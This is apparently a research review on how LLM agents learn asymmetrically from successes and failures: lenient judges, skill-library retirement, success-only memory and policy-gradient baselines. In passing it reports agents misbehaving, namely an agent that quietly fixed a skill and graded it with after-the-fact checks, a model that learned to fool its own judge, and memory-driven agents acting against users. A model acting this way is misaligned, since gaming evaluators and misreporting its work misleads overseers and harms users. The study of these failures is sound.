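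Two of Liu's other conclusions depend on these zeros: that self-judging protects an agent from carry-over, and that carry-over fades as the number of runs increases. Repeating an experiment more times shouldn't change its true average, but adding failed runs would pull the reported average towards zero.

### What the judge had to go on

An agent can learn which strategy works only if the judge can tell apart the answers that different strategies produce. Liu checked this by comparing the words in 60 answers, one for each combination of six strategies and ten tasks. The average Jaccard similarity, the share of distinct words in two answers that appear in both, was 0.066 for answers written with the same strategy and 0.061 for answers written with different ones, so the strategy predicted very little about an answer's wording.

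This check may be too strict. With only one answer per combination, two answers that share a strategy always come from different tasks, so they would have few words in common even if the strategy strongly shaped how each was written. A fairer check would generate several answers to the same task and test whether those written with the same strategy have more words in common than those written with different ones.

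The strategies' answers differed clearly in length, and the step-by-step answers were the longest, averaging 1,428 characters. Average length closely tracked the weights from the GPT-4o run across the six strategies, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but the correlation across the 60 individual answers was only 0.22 and not significant.

But the judge may have seen only a small part of this difference. The reference prompt in *EPC* includes only the first 300 characters of each answer, about a fifth of a typical step-by-step answer. It also names the strategy behind each answer, so a judge could favour the label "step_by_step" regardless of the text. The drawn strategy's answer always comes first, so a judge that tended to pick the first answer would pass every strategy equally often. Liu writes that the order alternated in the first experiments, so the prompt may have changed.

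The step-by-step strategy was both the fixed rival and a candidate, which makes the verdicts harder to interpret. To test whether this overlap produced the carry-over, Liu removed the strategy from the candidates in ten runs with another Qwen model as the judge. The average γ values were 1.04 and 1.08, which Liu takes as evidence that carry-over is real. The overlap therefore can't be the sole cause of high γ values, but these averages are still no higher than coin flips would give.

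### Updates weighted by confidence

In *Calibrating the Evaluator*, Liu tried to reduce carry-over with the rule mentioned earlier, which adds 0.08 × (2c − 1) to the drawn strategy's weight, where c is the judge's probability that this strategy's answer is better. A certain win adds 0.08, a certain loss subtracts 0.08, and a probability of 50% changes nothing. Equally certain wins and losses therefore change the weight by the same amount, but most steps are much smaller than before.

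Over five runs, γ fell by 20% (from 0.924 to 0.744) in the text-to-visual direction and by 49% (from 1.580 to 0.806) in the visual-to-text direction. JSD fell by 45% and 67%, respectively. About 31% of the judge's probabilities were between 0.4 and 0.6, and Liu argues that the new rule stops these weak preferences from building up.

Smaller steps could produce the same drop even if the verdicts were meaningless. The judge's probabilities averaged 0.64 with a spread of 0.12 for one direction, and 0.58 with a spread of 0.14 for the other. If the probabilities were similar in all four phases, the average squared step was about a fifth of its size under the ordinary rule. Repeating the coin-flip calculation with steps of that size gives a γ between 0.7 and 0.8, close to the reported 0.744 and 0.806. Liu suggests the remaining 0.8 or so may be the least distortion possible with this judge, but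 it could equally be the noise that remains when the agent takes smaller steps.

The control with equal steps doesn't rule this out, because its steps were 0.06 each, still much larger than a typical confidence-weighted step. Liu compares the control's values of 0.868 and 1.024 with the same confidence-weighted results, 0.744 and 0.806, and finds reductions of 14% and 21%. A useful control would keep the win-or-loss verdicts and shrink the steps until their average squared size matched that of the confidence-weighted steps.

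The paper is also inconsistent about its models and results. Liu names DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the answering model and GLM5.2 as the judge in the abstract and main results, but DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4o in the description of the set-up. Liu gives the reduction in γ as 20–49% in some places and 23–31% in others. Another researcher couldn't repeat the experiment exactly without knowing which models produced the numbers.

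### Repeats and follow-ups

No other research group appears to have repeated these experiments. *EPC* has anonymous authors but uses the same measurements. It adds four sets of runs from 27 June with different combinations of models and services, in which carry-over from text to visual tasks averaged between 0.72 and 0.99. The procedure therefore gives similar numbers with several judges, but this would also happen if most of γ were noise.

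In *Contagion Networks*, where real judges moved the weights about as far as coin flips did, Liu also tried 36 combinations of win and loss steps, with each step between 0.01 and 0.2. This is the widest test of step sizes in the series, but Liu reports each result only as a single number for the whole network, which by definition exceeds 1 whenever any agent's weights move. For agents built on the same model, the number ranged from 1.07 to 2.34, although according to the figure's caption it never exceeded 1. The results don't separate the effect of larger steps from the effect of unequal ones.

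Having three judges vote reduced the movement of the weights by 69% on average. Liu attributes this to averaging, but a majority vote of three coin flips is still a coin flip, so averaging out random verdicts can't be the reason. In one set of runs, the movement with three judges was 0.073, about half of what coin flips had produced. It is unclear why real judges would move the weights less than coin flips do.

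There is little evidence on whether any of this affects the quality of an agent's work. In a small pilot, three agents each attempted ten programming problems before and after judging one another. Together they solved 5 of 30 before and 9 of 30 after. The pilot was too small to show an improvement, but there was no sign of harm.

Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, tested whether a judge's preferences can spread through stored examples. A judge that favored long answers picked the best of four candidates for each task, and a second agent then solved new tasks with the stored winners in its prompt. With an older DeepSeek model, the second agent's scores shifted by 13.18 on Liu's distance measure. The shift was 0.00 with a newer DeepSeek model and with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A preference for answers that cite authorities didn't spread in any of 15 controlled runs, and an earlier positive result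 didn't replicate. The zeros for length are suspicious, because different examples in a prompt would normally change the length of at least some answers. The experiment had no separate steps for wins and losses, so it can't test their effect.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test could separate the judge from the learning rule. A researcher could collect a large bank of verdicts once and replay them to thousands of simulated agents. This is possible because the judge has no access to the agent's weights, so its verdicts don't depend on how the agent learns. The comparison would use the same judge for every learning rule, even if the judge model later changed.

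The bank might cover ten strategies and 16 tasks, with 20 pairs of answers for each combination. The fixed rival would be left out of the candidates. The judge would see full answers without strategy names and compare each pair in both orders. Generating the answers and verdicts would take about 12,800 calls, roughly half as many as Liu's main set. The researcher would record every unreadable verdict instead of treating it as a round without learning.

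The simulated agents would then vary in four ways:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Steps after a win and a loss | 0.08 and 0.04; 0.06 and 0.06; 0.04 and 0.08 |
| What the agent updates | Weights by adding; weights by multiplying; a separate score for each strategy |
| Verdicts | Coin flips; invented verdicts with known win rates; the recorded bank |
| Habit | None; a fixed bonus for the strategy just used, whatever the verdict |

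For the agent with separate scores, the two steps would be learning rates, and a softmax rule would turn the scores into choices. This agent is needed because it is the only one with expectations that can be too high. It would need about 500 rounds instead of 30 because each score moves by only a small fraction of each surprise.

The researcher would measure optimism as each strategy's final score minus its true win rate in the bank. For a frequently used strategy that wins half the time, this difference should be about 0.17 with learning rates of 0.08 for wins and 0.04 for losses, and about zero with equal rates. For the agents that have only weights, the researcher could instead measure how much poor choices lower the win rate, by subtracting the average win rate under the final weights from the best strategy's win rate.

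The researcher would measure repetition by recording how often the agent draws the same strategy again after a win and after a loss. Halfway through, the researcher would swap the win rates of the best and worst strategies and count the rounds until the agent preferred the new best one. An agent with equal step sizes for wins and losses, but a habit of repeating strategies, would show how much of this persistence can occur without unequal learning.

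Given the variation seen in May, an experiment would need about 230 runs per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 in γ. With the 30 runs that *EPC* recommends, it would reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.3 or more. Simulated agents cost almost nothing to run, so 1,000 runs for each of the 54 combinations would be practical. A smaller set of live runs, with the settings in random order on the same day, could then check whether agents behave the same way when the judge responds to them directly.

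## Judges that pass failures and memories that keep successes

An agent that gives wins and losses the same weight can still overrate its actions if it misses some of its losses. A judge may mark a failure as a success, or the agent may discard the record of a failure without learning from it. Both happen in agents that build a library of skills, which are short written instructions the agent saves and adds to its prompt for similar tasks.

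### What false passes do to a skill's record

Suppose a skill truly succeeds at a rate s, and the judge passes a share f of its failures. If the judge also recognises every success, the agent sees a success rate of

observed rate = s + f(1 − s)

If a judge passes 40% of failures, a skill that works 30% of the time appears to work 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 58% of the time. An agent that deletes any skill with an observed success rate of 50% or less will probably keep this one.

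More trials make the agent more likely to keep the skill by mistake. After 20 trials, the skill still has a 31% chance of looking bad enough to delete. That chance falls to about 6% after 100 trials and practically zero after 1,000, because the agent's estimate gets closer to 58% even though the true figure is 30%.

The formula can also be written as f + s(1 − f), which shows that the observed rate never settles below f. If the cut-off is c, the agent reliably deletes only skills whose true success rate is below

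(c − f) / (1 − f)

With a cut-off of 50% and a judge that passes 40% of failures, the agent discards only skills that work less than 17% of the time. If the judge passes more than half of all failures, even a skill that never works will survive, however much data the agent collects.

Errors in both directions do less damage. If the judge gets 40% of successes and 40% of failures wrong, the same skill appears to work 46% of the time, and the agent eventually deletes it. With a 50% cut-off, such errors only slow the decision, provided the judge is right more often than wrong.

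### When an agent stops retiring bad skills

*Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses such a cut-off. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, used and retired its own skills over 100 rounds of hard programming tasks graded by automatic tests. Each skill's score was its successes minus its failures, divided by its trials. The agent retired a skill once it had at least 100 trials and a score of −0.10 or lower, equivalent to an observed success rate of 45% or less. It also kept at most 50 active skills and dropped the lowest-scoring one when it needed room.

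Success on 40 held-out tasks rose from about 26% to 58%, averaged over three runs. In a variation that retired skills after only 20 trials if they had worked less than 50% of the time, the library shrank to two skills and success fell by about two percentage points. A skill that truly works 55% of the time has a 41% chance of failing that early check. None of the eight variations switched retirement off completely, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from retirement.

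The same seven researchers then studied lenient judges in *The Blind Curator* (2026). They deliberately corrupted an exact, rule-based score, so they knew which verdicts were false. Their main tests used report writing, with code generation as a check. Retirement still worked under symmetric noise, but it stopped working once false passes exceeded a sharp threshold, and more data could not fix it. This happened in both kinds of task and at different failure rates. The problem was absent only with graders that gave almost no false passes.

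The formula suggests why even mild leniency can matter. With the 45% cut-off from *Library Drift*, a false-pass rate of 20% protects every skill that works more than 31% of the time from removal. If the worst skills in a library work 40% of the time, a false-pass rate of 9% is enough to protect every skill. *SkillMentor* (2026) describes an agent that removes a skill when its success rate falls below 5%. If a judge supplied that agent's outcomes, a false-pass rate above 5% would protect every skill.

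An operator might not notice that retirement had stopped, because skills can still disappear when the library is full. The researchers therefore had to count those removals separately. The agent's work got worse only where the false passes also stopped it from writing new skills. The agent in *Library Drift* writes a skill after at least three failures share a pattern, so hidden failures would give it fewer occasions to write one.

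Elsewhere, quality held steady. One likely reason is that the limit on library size removes skills based only on how they rank against each other. If the judge is equally lenient towards all of them, worse skills still score lower and are removed first.

Zhang and colleagues propose a low-effort audit that an operator can run before using a judge. The operator plants known defects and checks whether the judge catches them. If the judge passes 80 of 200 defective outputs, its estimated false-pass rate is 40%, give or take seven percentage points. The audit will underestimate this rate if the planted defects are easier to spot than the agent's own mistakes. The group's follow-up, *Who Grades the Grader?* (2026), replaces the opaque judge with a set of small defect detectors that people can inspect, and tests the set on examples it wasn't trained on.

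A rule for retiring skills can also err systematically even when every verdict is correct. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines rules that retire a skill when the agent scores about the same with and without it. The scores match when the model no longer needs the skill, but also when it fails either way. One published rule of this kind removed more than half of the skills in the latter case. More runs would measure the difference in scores more precisely, but they wouldn't show which case applies.

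A judge that passes everything gives the agent no information about which attempts worked. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens without any verdicts. Six models each rewrote expert skills thirty times, with instructions to find problems and improve them. Agents using the rewritten skills had pass rates 15 percentage points lower on average, so skills can get worse even when the agent has no wins or losses to weigh. The rewrites kept 84% of the content that the models consistently wrote when given only the topic, but just 23% of the content they never wrote on their own.

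### How often real judges pass failures

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 recordings of agents using computers and phones. Three people labelled each recording, and senior reviewers settled any disagreements. The judges read the agent's written thoughts and actions and saw its last five screenshots.

Across all the judges, false passes outnumbered missed successes by three to one. The recordings included about 1.3 failures for every success, which explains only part of the imbalance. The table shows five of the judges. The hard set contains 284 recordings, mostly ones the human labellers disagreed about, so it shows how judges handle deceptive cases rather than typical ones.

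| Judge | False passes, all | Missed successes, all | False passes, hard set | Missed successes, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 9% | 30% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 19% | 35% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18% | 4% | 50% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 3% | 83% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 54% | under 1% | 98% | 1% |

If these rates applied to a skill library that retires skills with a judged success rate below 45%, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge would retire skills with a true success rate below about 42%. With GPT-4o the limit would be about 21%, and with Qwen3-VL-30B the agent would retire nothing. Leniency isn't universal, since Claude Haiku 4.5 missed successes more often than it passed failures.

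The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work. Removing the written thoughts and actions changed 23% of the verdicts. Altering the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%, about as many as rerunning the same judge with some randomness. A failed run that ends with a confident claim of success is therefore likely to pass. A majority vote of the three best judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the three tended to make the same mistakes.

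A judge can also mistake a defect for a strength. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that gave some code 4 out of 5 where a human gave it 2. The judge had examined a part of the code that destroyed information about errors and praised it as defensive.

Sometimes an evaluator judges the final result correctly but attributes it to the wrong cause. In a case from *AEVAL* (2026), a skill failed on its first run because a configuration entry was missing. The agent quietly repaired the skill, ran it again and gave it a perfect grade, using checks it had written after seeing the corrected output. Even a perfect judge of the final result would have credited the original skill, so an evaluator also has to record whether the agent changed the skill.

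### Answers that become more convincing

A judge's false-pass rate can rise as an agent adapts to it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school maths problems, and told it not to work through them first so that its accuracy would stay low. The model then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had passed.

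After two rounds of training, the judge passed 94% of answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In one of the three runs, the false-pass rate rose from 65% to 91%. With a true success rate of 20% and a false-pass rate of 91%, the earlier formula gives an observed rate of 93%, close to the judge's actual pass rate.

When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's passes, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the judge's pass rate was not inflated, so the training method alone doesn't explain the inflation. Judges from other model families also passed the wrong answers. Even when three different judges had to approve an answer, 55% of the wrong ones passed.

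The inflation was much smaller when the model could reason before answering, because it got most problems right and had fewer wrong answers to make look right. With a different model, Gemma 3, the inflation appeared in three of five runs, so training against a lenient judge doesn't always produce it.

A prompt that told the judge to recompute the answer still left a false-pass rate of 72%. Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before assessing the given one lowered the rate to 1.2%, even though it could still see the given answer. When used as a training reward, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the given answer passed none of about 380 wrong answers.

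Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, give a simple model of why this can work. A judge that solves the problem independently passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. If it is right with probability c, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other k − 1 possible answers, then

f = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

A judge that solves four-option questions itself with 60% accuracy, and passes only answers that match its own, would pass 13% of wrong answers. Chen and colleagues assume that judges already work this way when they have no reference answer. But Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself, so it would have passed at most 7% of wrong answers if it had compared them with its own solutions. It passed 72%, which shows that it was relying on the answer it had been shown.

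The remedy works only if the judge can solve the task and has an answer to compare with its own. On programming problems, committing to an answer first helped larger judges but made the smallest one slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. A report has no single correct answer, so this version of the remedy wouldn't work for the report-writing task in *The Blind Curator*.

Removing false passes also doesn't guarantee better results. Chen and colleagues let judges decide which changes to a skill an agent should accept. Two judges that couldn't reliably tell right answers from wrong ones let harmful changes through at rates of 33% and 50%. A better judge accepted no harmful changes but rejected 44% of the useful ones, and its agent did no better than one that accepted changes at random. Each result comes from only two or three runs.

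### Remembering only what worked

Even if every verdict is correct, an agent that stores only its successes can't tell how often a method failed. Suppose it has used method A 90 times with a 40% success rate, and method B 10 times with an 80% success rate. Its memory holds 36 successes for A and 8 for B, so A looks more proven. If it had also kept the failures, it could compare 36 out of 90 with 8 out of 10.

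False passes make a memory that keeps only successes even less reliable. If an agent succeeds on 30% of its attempts, and the judge passes all of those and 40% of the failures, about 48% of the stored "successes" are really failures. A separate store for failures doesn't fix this, because the judge has already labeled those failures as successes.

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, built an agent that writes lessons from both successes and failures, using a language model's verdicts to tell them apart. On web-browsing tasks, it did better than an agent with no memory and one that stored only routines from successful attempts:

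| Language model | No memory | Successful routines only | Lessons from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

The two memory systems also recorded experience differently, so this comparison can't show how much the failures contributed. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) isolates their effect better. Its agent, built on GPT-5.5, attempted 720 tasks in each of four conditions, which differed only in the lessons it could use. It answered 68.1% of tasks correctly with no memory, 71.0% with lessons from failures, 72.2% with lessons from successes and 73.2% with both. All three kinds of memory helped, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant.

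Lessons from failures helped the agent find more of the tools it needed, while lessons from successes helped it make fewer wrong calls and finish in fewer steps. An agent that stores only successes may therefore work efficiently but overlook options it hasn't tried.

Other comparisons disagree about which kind is more useful:

- In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), memory from failed runs beat memory from successful ones on two benchmarks, and a combination did best. With a simpler memory that stored only the lessons, using failed runs alone also produced the most regressions, at more than 9% on both benchmarks.
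- *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) found that successes worked better as condensed records of what the agent had done. For one of its models, failures worked better as general principles.
- In a study of robots, *F³* (2026), 35 of the 67 episodes that the robot completed used at least one record from a failed run.

These results measure how useful the memories are, not whether storing only successes makes an agent overconfident. A researcher could test that by asking each agent to predict its chance of success before every task and comparing the predictions with the outcomes.

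A stored success can also go out of date. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents repeated a type of task after the correct procedure had changed. Agents with their own out-of-date experience succeeded 46% of the time, and only 30% of them checked the result after their first change. When the researchers instead wrote a history that included such a check, 84% of the agents copied the check and 88% of attempts succeeded. The steps agents copied from a past success therefore mattered as much as the fact that it had worked.

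Even when an agent repeats a stored success and fails, the memory may not have caused the failure. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) reports that a robot agent reused stored positions in 41 of its 93 failures. But on a nut-tightening task, it reused them just as heavily in its 14 successes as in its six failures.

### Repeating what earned a good rating

Memory can also preserve an action that got a good rating but should have counted as a failure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this with 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. The agents often repeated whatever had earned good ratings, even when it no longer served the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent recommended deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

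Across the seven models tested, the agents acted against those interests in 72% of cases on average with the histories, and in none without them. Telling the agents to treat memories as references and decide independently lowered the rate to 51%.

The researchers had written these histories by hand, so they also ran a 100-round simulation in which a customer-service agent built up its own. Its behaviour stayed stable for the first 50 rounds. It then gave a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its rate of unsafe responses had jumped.

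One good rating seems to have had a large effect, as it would in a learner with a high α+. But the simulation used only ten test requests at each check, and nobody measured how the agent would have reacted to a bad rating of the same size. A learner with equally high learning rates for wins and losses would also have changed quickly after the good rating.

The agent's memory system stores failures as well as successes, but the refund never counted as a failure. The customer was satisfied, and the rating measured that accurately. It was a false pass only for the business, which had paid an unjustified refund. Storing more failures wouldn't prevent this, but a second rating from someone who checked whether the refund was justified could.

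### Telling a lenient judge from an optimistic learner

A lenient judge reports some failures to the agent as successes, while a high α+ makes the agent learn more from each success. For many skills, these effects are hard to tell apart. The table compares two learners. The first has equal learning rates and a judge that passes 40% of failures. The second has an accurate judge and learning rates of 0.3 for successes and 0.1 for failures.

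| True success rate | Estimate with a lenient judge | Estimate with unequal learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 10% | 46% | 25% |
| 30% | 58% | 56% |
| 50% | 70% | 75% |
| 90% | 94% | 96% |

The difference is clearest for a skill that never works. An unequal learner with an accurate judge gets no wins to exaggerate, so its estimate falls to zero. With the lenient judge, the estimate stays at 40%. An operator could therefore test for a lenient judge by adding a skill that is certain to fail and watching its score. *The Blind Curator* uses the same idea with planted defects, but tests the judge directly, without waiting for the agent to learn.

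The two problems also need different fixes. A designer can remove a learner's bias by making its learning rates equal or by having it count successes and failures, like the agent in *Library Drift*, but neither change helps if the counts are wrong.

Making the agent learn more from losses only partly compensates for a lenient judge. If α− is just over three times α+, the estimate for the skill that works 30% of the time falls from 58% to the correct 30%. But the estimate for a skill that never works is still 17%, and the estimate for one that works 90% of the time is now too low, at 83%.

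If the operator knows the false-pass rate and it is the same for every skill, a better correction is to reverse the original formula:

s = (observed rate − f) / (1 − f)

For the 58% skill, this gives (0.58 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 30%. But the OSReward judges passed far more failures on hard cases than on the full set, and Zhou's judge became more lenient as the model trained against it. An operator using this correction would have to keep checking fresh samples of the agent's work, because an audit done before deployment may no longer apply.

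## Training a model's weights on its successes and failures

An agent that stores skills changes what its language model reads. Developers can also change the model itself by training its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. They often use maths or programming problems, because a program can mark each answer right or wrong. A developer could make each success count for more than each failure, as in Liu's agent. If the model trains only on answers it has just produced, this imbalance doesn't change the average direction of learning. It can still affect how varied the model's answers stay, and it matters much more when the model trains on old answers.

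### How a policy gradient works

The usual training method is the policy gradient. The model answers a question, and a checker gives the answer a reward r, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y, and g(y) for the direction in which to change the parameters to raise the logarithm of π(y) fastest. Training then makes the update

change in parameters = step size × (r − b) × g(y)

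Training makes an answer more likely when its reward r is above the reference level b, and less likely when r is below b. If b is the model's average reward on that question, r − b is the same prediction error as in the bandit models.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, samples several answers to each question and uses their average reward as the reference level. For a simple form of GRPO, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the push as 1 − p for a success and −p for a failure, where p is the share of the group that passed. If one answer in eight is right, it gets a push of +0.875 and each wrong answer gets −0.125. If seven are right, each gets +0.125 and the wrong one gets −0.875. Each answer with the rarer outcome gets a larger push than each answer with the more common one, whether the rarer outcome is success or failure.

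### Why unequal weighting cancels out

Now suppose a developer replaces r − b with α+ for every success and −α− for every failure. Averaged over all the answers the model might give, the update is

α+ × (sum of π(y)g(y) over right answers) − α− × (sum of π(y)g(y) over wrong answers)

Each term π(y)g(y) is the direction that raises π(y) itself. The probabilities always add up to one, so they can't all rise together, and the sum over all answers is zero. The sum over wrong answers is therefore exactly the negative of the sum over right ones. Write G for the sum over right answers, which is the direction that raises the model's success rate fastest. Then

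average update = (α+ + α−) × G

The two multipliers affect only the speed of learning. They are equivalent to a reference level of α−/(α+ + α−) with a larger or smaller step. Multipliers of 0.3 for successes and 0.1 for failures give a reference level of 0.25. Training on successes alone gives a level of 0, and training on failures alone gives a level of 1.

For example, suppose a model chooses between two answers and has a 20% chance of picking the right one. The table shows how far each outcome moves the log-odds of the right answer.

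| α+ and α− | After a success (20% of tries) | After a failure (80% of tries) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.064 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.064 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.064 |
| 0.4 and 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.064 |
| 0 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.064 |

This same cancellation removed most of the effect of unequal steps on Liu's strategy weights. The model also has no separate estimate of each answer's value for unequal multipliers to inflate.

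Training on many questions is an exception. If the developer multiplies GRPO's prediction errors by α+ and α−, the speed of learning on each question becomes α+(1 − p) + α−p. With α+ = 0.3 and α− = 0.1, the speed is 0.28 for a question the model gets right 10% of the time and 0.12 for one it gets right 90% of the time. The model still moves in the right direction on each question, but training puts more weight on the hard ones. A developer who wanted to emphasize easy questions could swap the multipliers.

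### Committing too early

The cancellation applies to the average over every answer the model could give, but each update uses only a small sample. Suppose a model knows two correct ways to solve a problem, uses each half the time and never makes a mistake. If it trains on successes alone, each update makes the method it has just used more likely. Neither method gains on average, but if the model happens to use one more often, it can come to favour that method so strongly that it rarely uses the other. Training on failures alone would leave the model unchanged, because it never fails. Using the average reward as the reference level would also leave it unchanged, because every reward equals the average.

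In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied how the reference level affects this kind of early commitment. In their simplest task, one option always paid 1 and the other always paid 0. They set the reference level to −1, so the pushes were +2 and +1, and the learner became more likely to repeat either choice, even the one that paid 0. They ran 100 learners for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. Between 5% and 22% of the learners ended up on the worse option, with the largest share at the largest step size.

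A low reference level can make updates noisier, so Chung and colleagues also compared two levels that produced equally noisy updates. The learners chose among three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. With the lower reference level, some of the 15 learners settled on the 0.7 option. With the higher one, all 15 reached the best option, though more slowly. Learning therefore depends on whether the reference level is too high or too low, as well as on how much noise it adds.

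This is policy-gradient training's closest parallel to perseveration. Pushes of +2 after a success and +1 after a failure are the same as a push of 1.5 for having made the choice, plus 0.5 for a success or minus 0.5 for a failure. The lower the reference level, the larger the push for making the choice is relative to the push for its outcome. But unlike a choice trace, which is separate from what the learner knows about payoffs, this tendency to repeat choices builds up in the same parameters as everything else the learner has learned.

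A moderate preference for wins, with steps of 0.08 after a win and 0.04 after a loss, corresponds to a reference level of one third. In the two-option task, Chung and colleagues show that any fixed level between 0 and 1 leads the learner to the better option, because a payoff of 0 then makes the learner less likely to repeat the choice. In the three-option task, the second-best option's payoff of 0.7 is above one third, so choosing that option could still make the learner more likely to choose it again.

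Their proofs that a learner can get stuck concern the natural policy gradient, which takes larger steps when it tries an unlikely option. They proved that a learner using the ordinary policy gradient finds the better of two options, although in simulations it also tended to commit early. A follow-up, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), concludes that a good reference level helps mainly by making updates less aggressive rather than by reducing noise. These results support using the model's average reward, instead of a low constant, as the reference level when training on fresh answers.

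### Training on only successes or only failures

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter maths model, on 7,500 problems with checkable answers. The model answered each problem eight times. Some versions learned only from right answers, some only from wrong ones, and some from both. The researchers then measured how often a single try was right, and how many problems the model got right at least once in 256 tries. The second measure shows whether the model still has varied ways to approach a problem.

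| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, successes at one tenth | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

The single-try results are close together, as expected if every method moves the model in the same average direction. The methods differ more over 256 tries. After training on successes alone, the model solved fewer MATH problems within 256 tries than it did before training, even though each try was more likely to be right. The AIME results are less reliable because that test has only 30 questions, so the gap between 43.3% and 46.7% is a single question. On AMC23, a third maths test, the untrained model and the failure-only model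 both solved every problem within 256 tries, while the success-only model solved 92.5%.

Zhu and colleagues measured the entropy of the models' outputs, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options. Entropy fell quickly in success-only training and stayed near its original level in failure-only training. They attribute this difference to how training shifts probability between possible words. Rewarding the chosen word takes probability from all the others, including good alternatives, while penalising a wrong word moves probability from it to the others according to how likely they already are.

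That explanation is incomplete, because the average update is the same in both cases. Suppose a model has two right answers with probabilities of 50% and 10%, and a wrong one with 40%. With a multiplier and step size of 1, success-only training raises the log-odds of the common right answer over the rare one by 0.16 on average. Failure-only training raises them by the same amount, because the common answer receives more of the probability taken from the wrong one. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* includes rich-get-richer effects like this one among the ways a model's starting tendencies shape its training.

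The extra loss of diversity must therefore come from something other than the average fresh update. Chance is one likely cause. Zhu and colleagues point out that failure-only training stops once the model no longer makes mistakes, whereas success-only training keeps reinforcing whichever right answers the model happens to produce. Reused answers may also contribute. Each batch covered 1,024 problems, and training updated the model after every 256, so the model had already changed by the time it learned from the later problems.

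Results with a second model, Qwen3-4B, were more lopsided. The researchers turned off its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and tested whether training could recover the lost ability. Failure-only training raised its single-try accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reached in thinking mode. GRPO reached 93.9%. Success-only training didn't improve the model, apparently because it reinforced the way the model was already answering. So two training methods can produce very different models even though their average updates point in the same direction at any one moment.

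The method in the last row of the table trained on both right and wrong answers but gave right ones one tenth of the weight. *AGPO* (2026) describes this as a reward of +0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The method is a good choice if people will sample many answers and can pick out a correct one, but it gains little over GRPO if they will use only the first answer. Zhu and colleagues recommend it for models that are already strong in the subject, since penalising wrong answers helps only if the model's other answers are better.

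Models can also learn more from some failures than from others, which a single multiplier for all failures doesn't account for. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that near misses give a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers, so it trains a separate model to write plausible but wrong reasoning.

### Learning from old answers

Generating and checking answers is slow, so developers often make many updates from the same set. The model then learns from answers that an older version produced, and unequal multipliers no longer cancel out. The directions g(y) add up to zero only when each is weighted by the current probability of its answer. Weighted by the older version's probabilities, their average points back towards that version. A lower reference level therefore moves the model towards the older version, and a higher one moves it away. *Group-Relative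 REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interpret a lowered reference level in this way.

Old failures are especially risky. Suppose the older version gave a wrong answer 40% of the time when it produced the set, and the model now gives it only 1% of the time. Training on fresh answers would penalise it about once in every 100 tries, but training on the old set still penalises it 40 times in every 100. Because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, these penalties can keep distorting the parameters long after the model has corrected the mistake.

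Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether favouring successes would help. They trained Llama 8B and Qwen 3B on MATH problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and generated new answers only every 250 updates. In one comparison, they trained Llama 8B seven times with the reference level set to the group's average reward and seven times with it set 0.1 lower. Accuracy fell sharply in every run that used the plain average. Training was more stable with the lower level, which they recommend.

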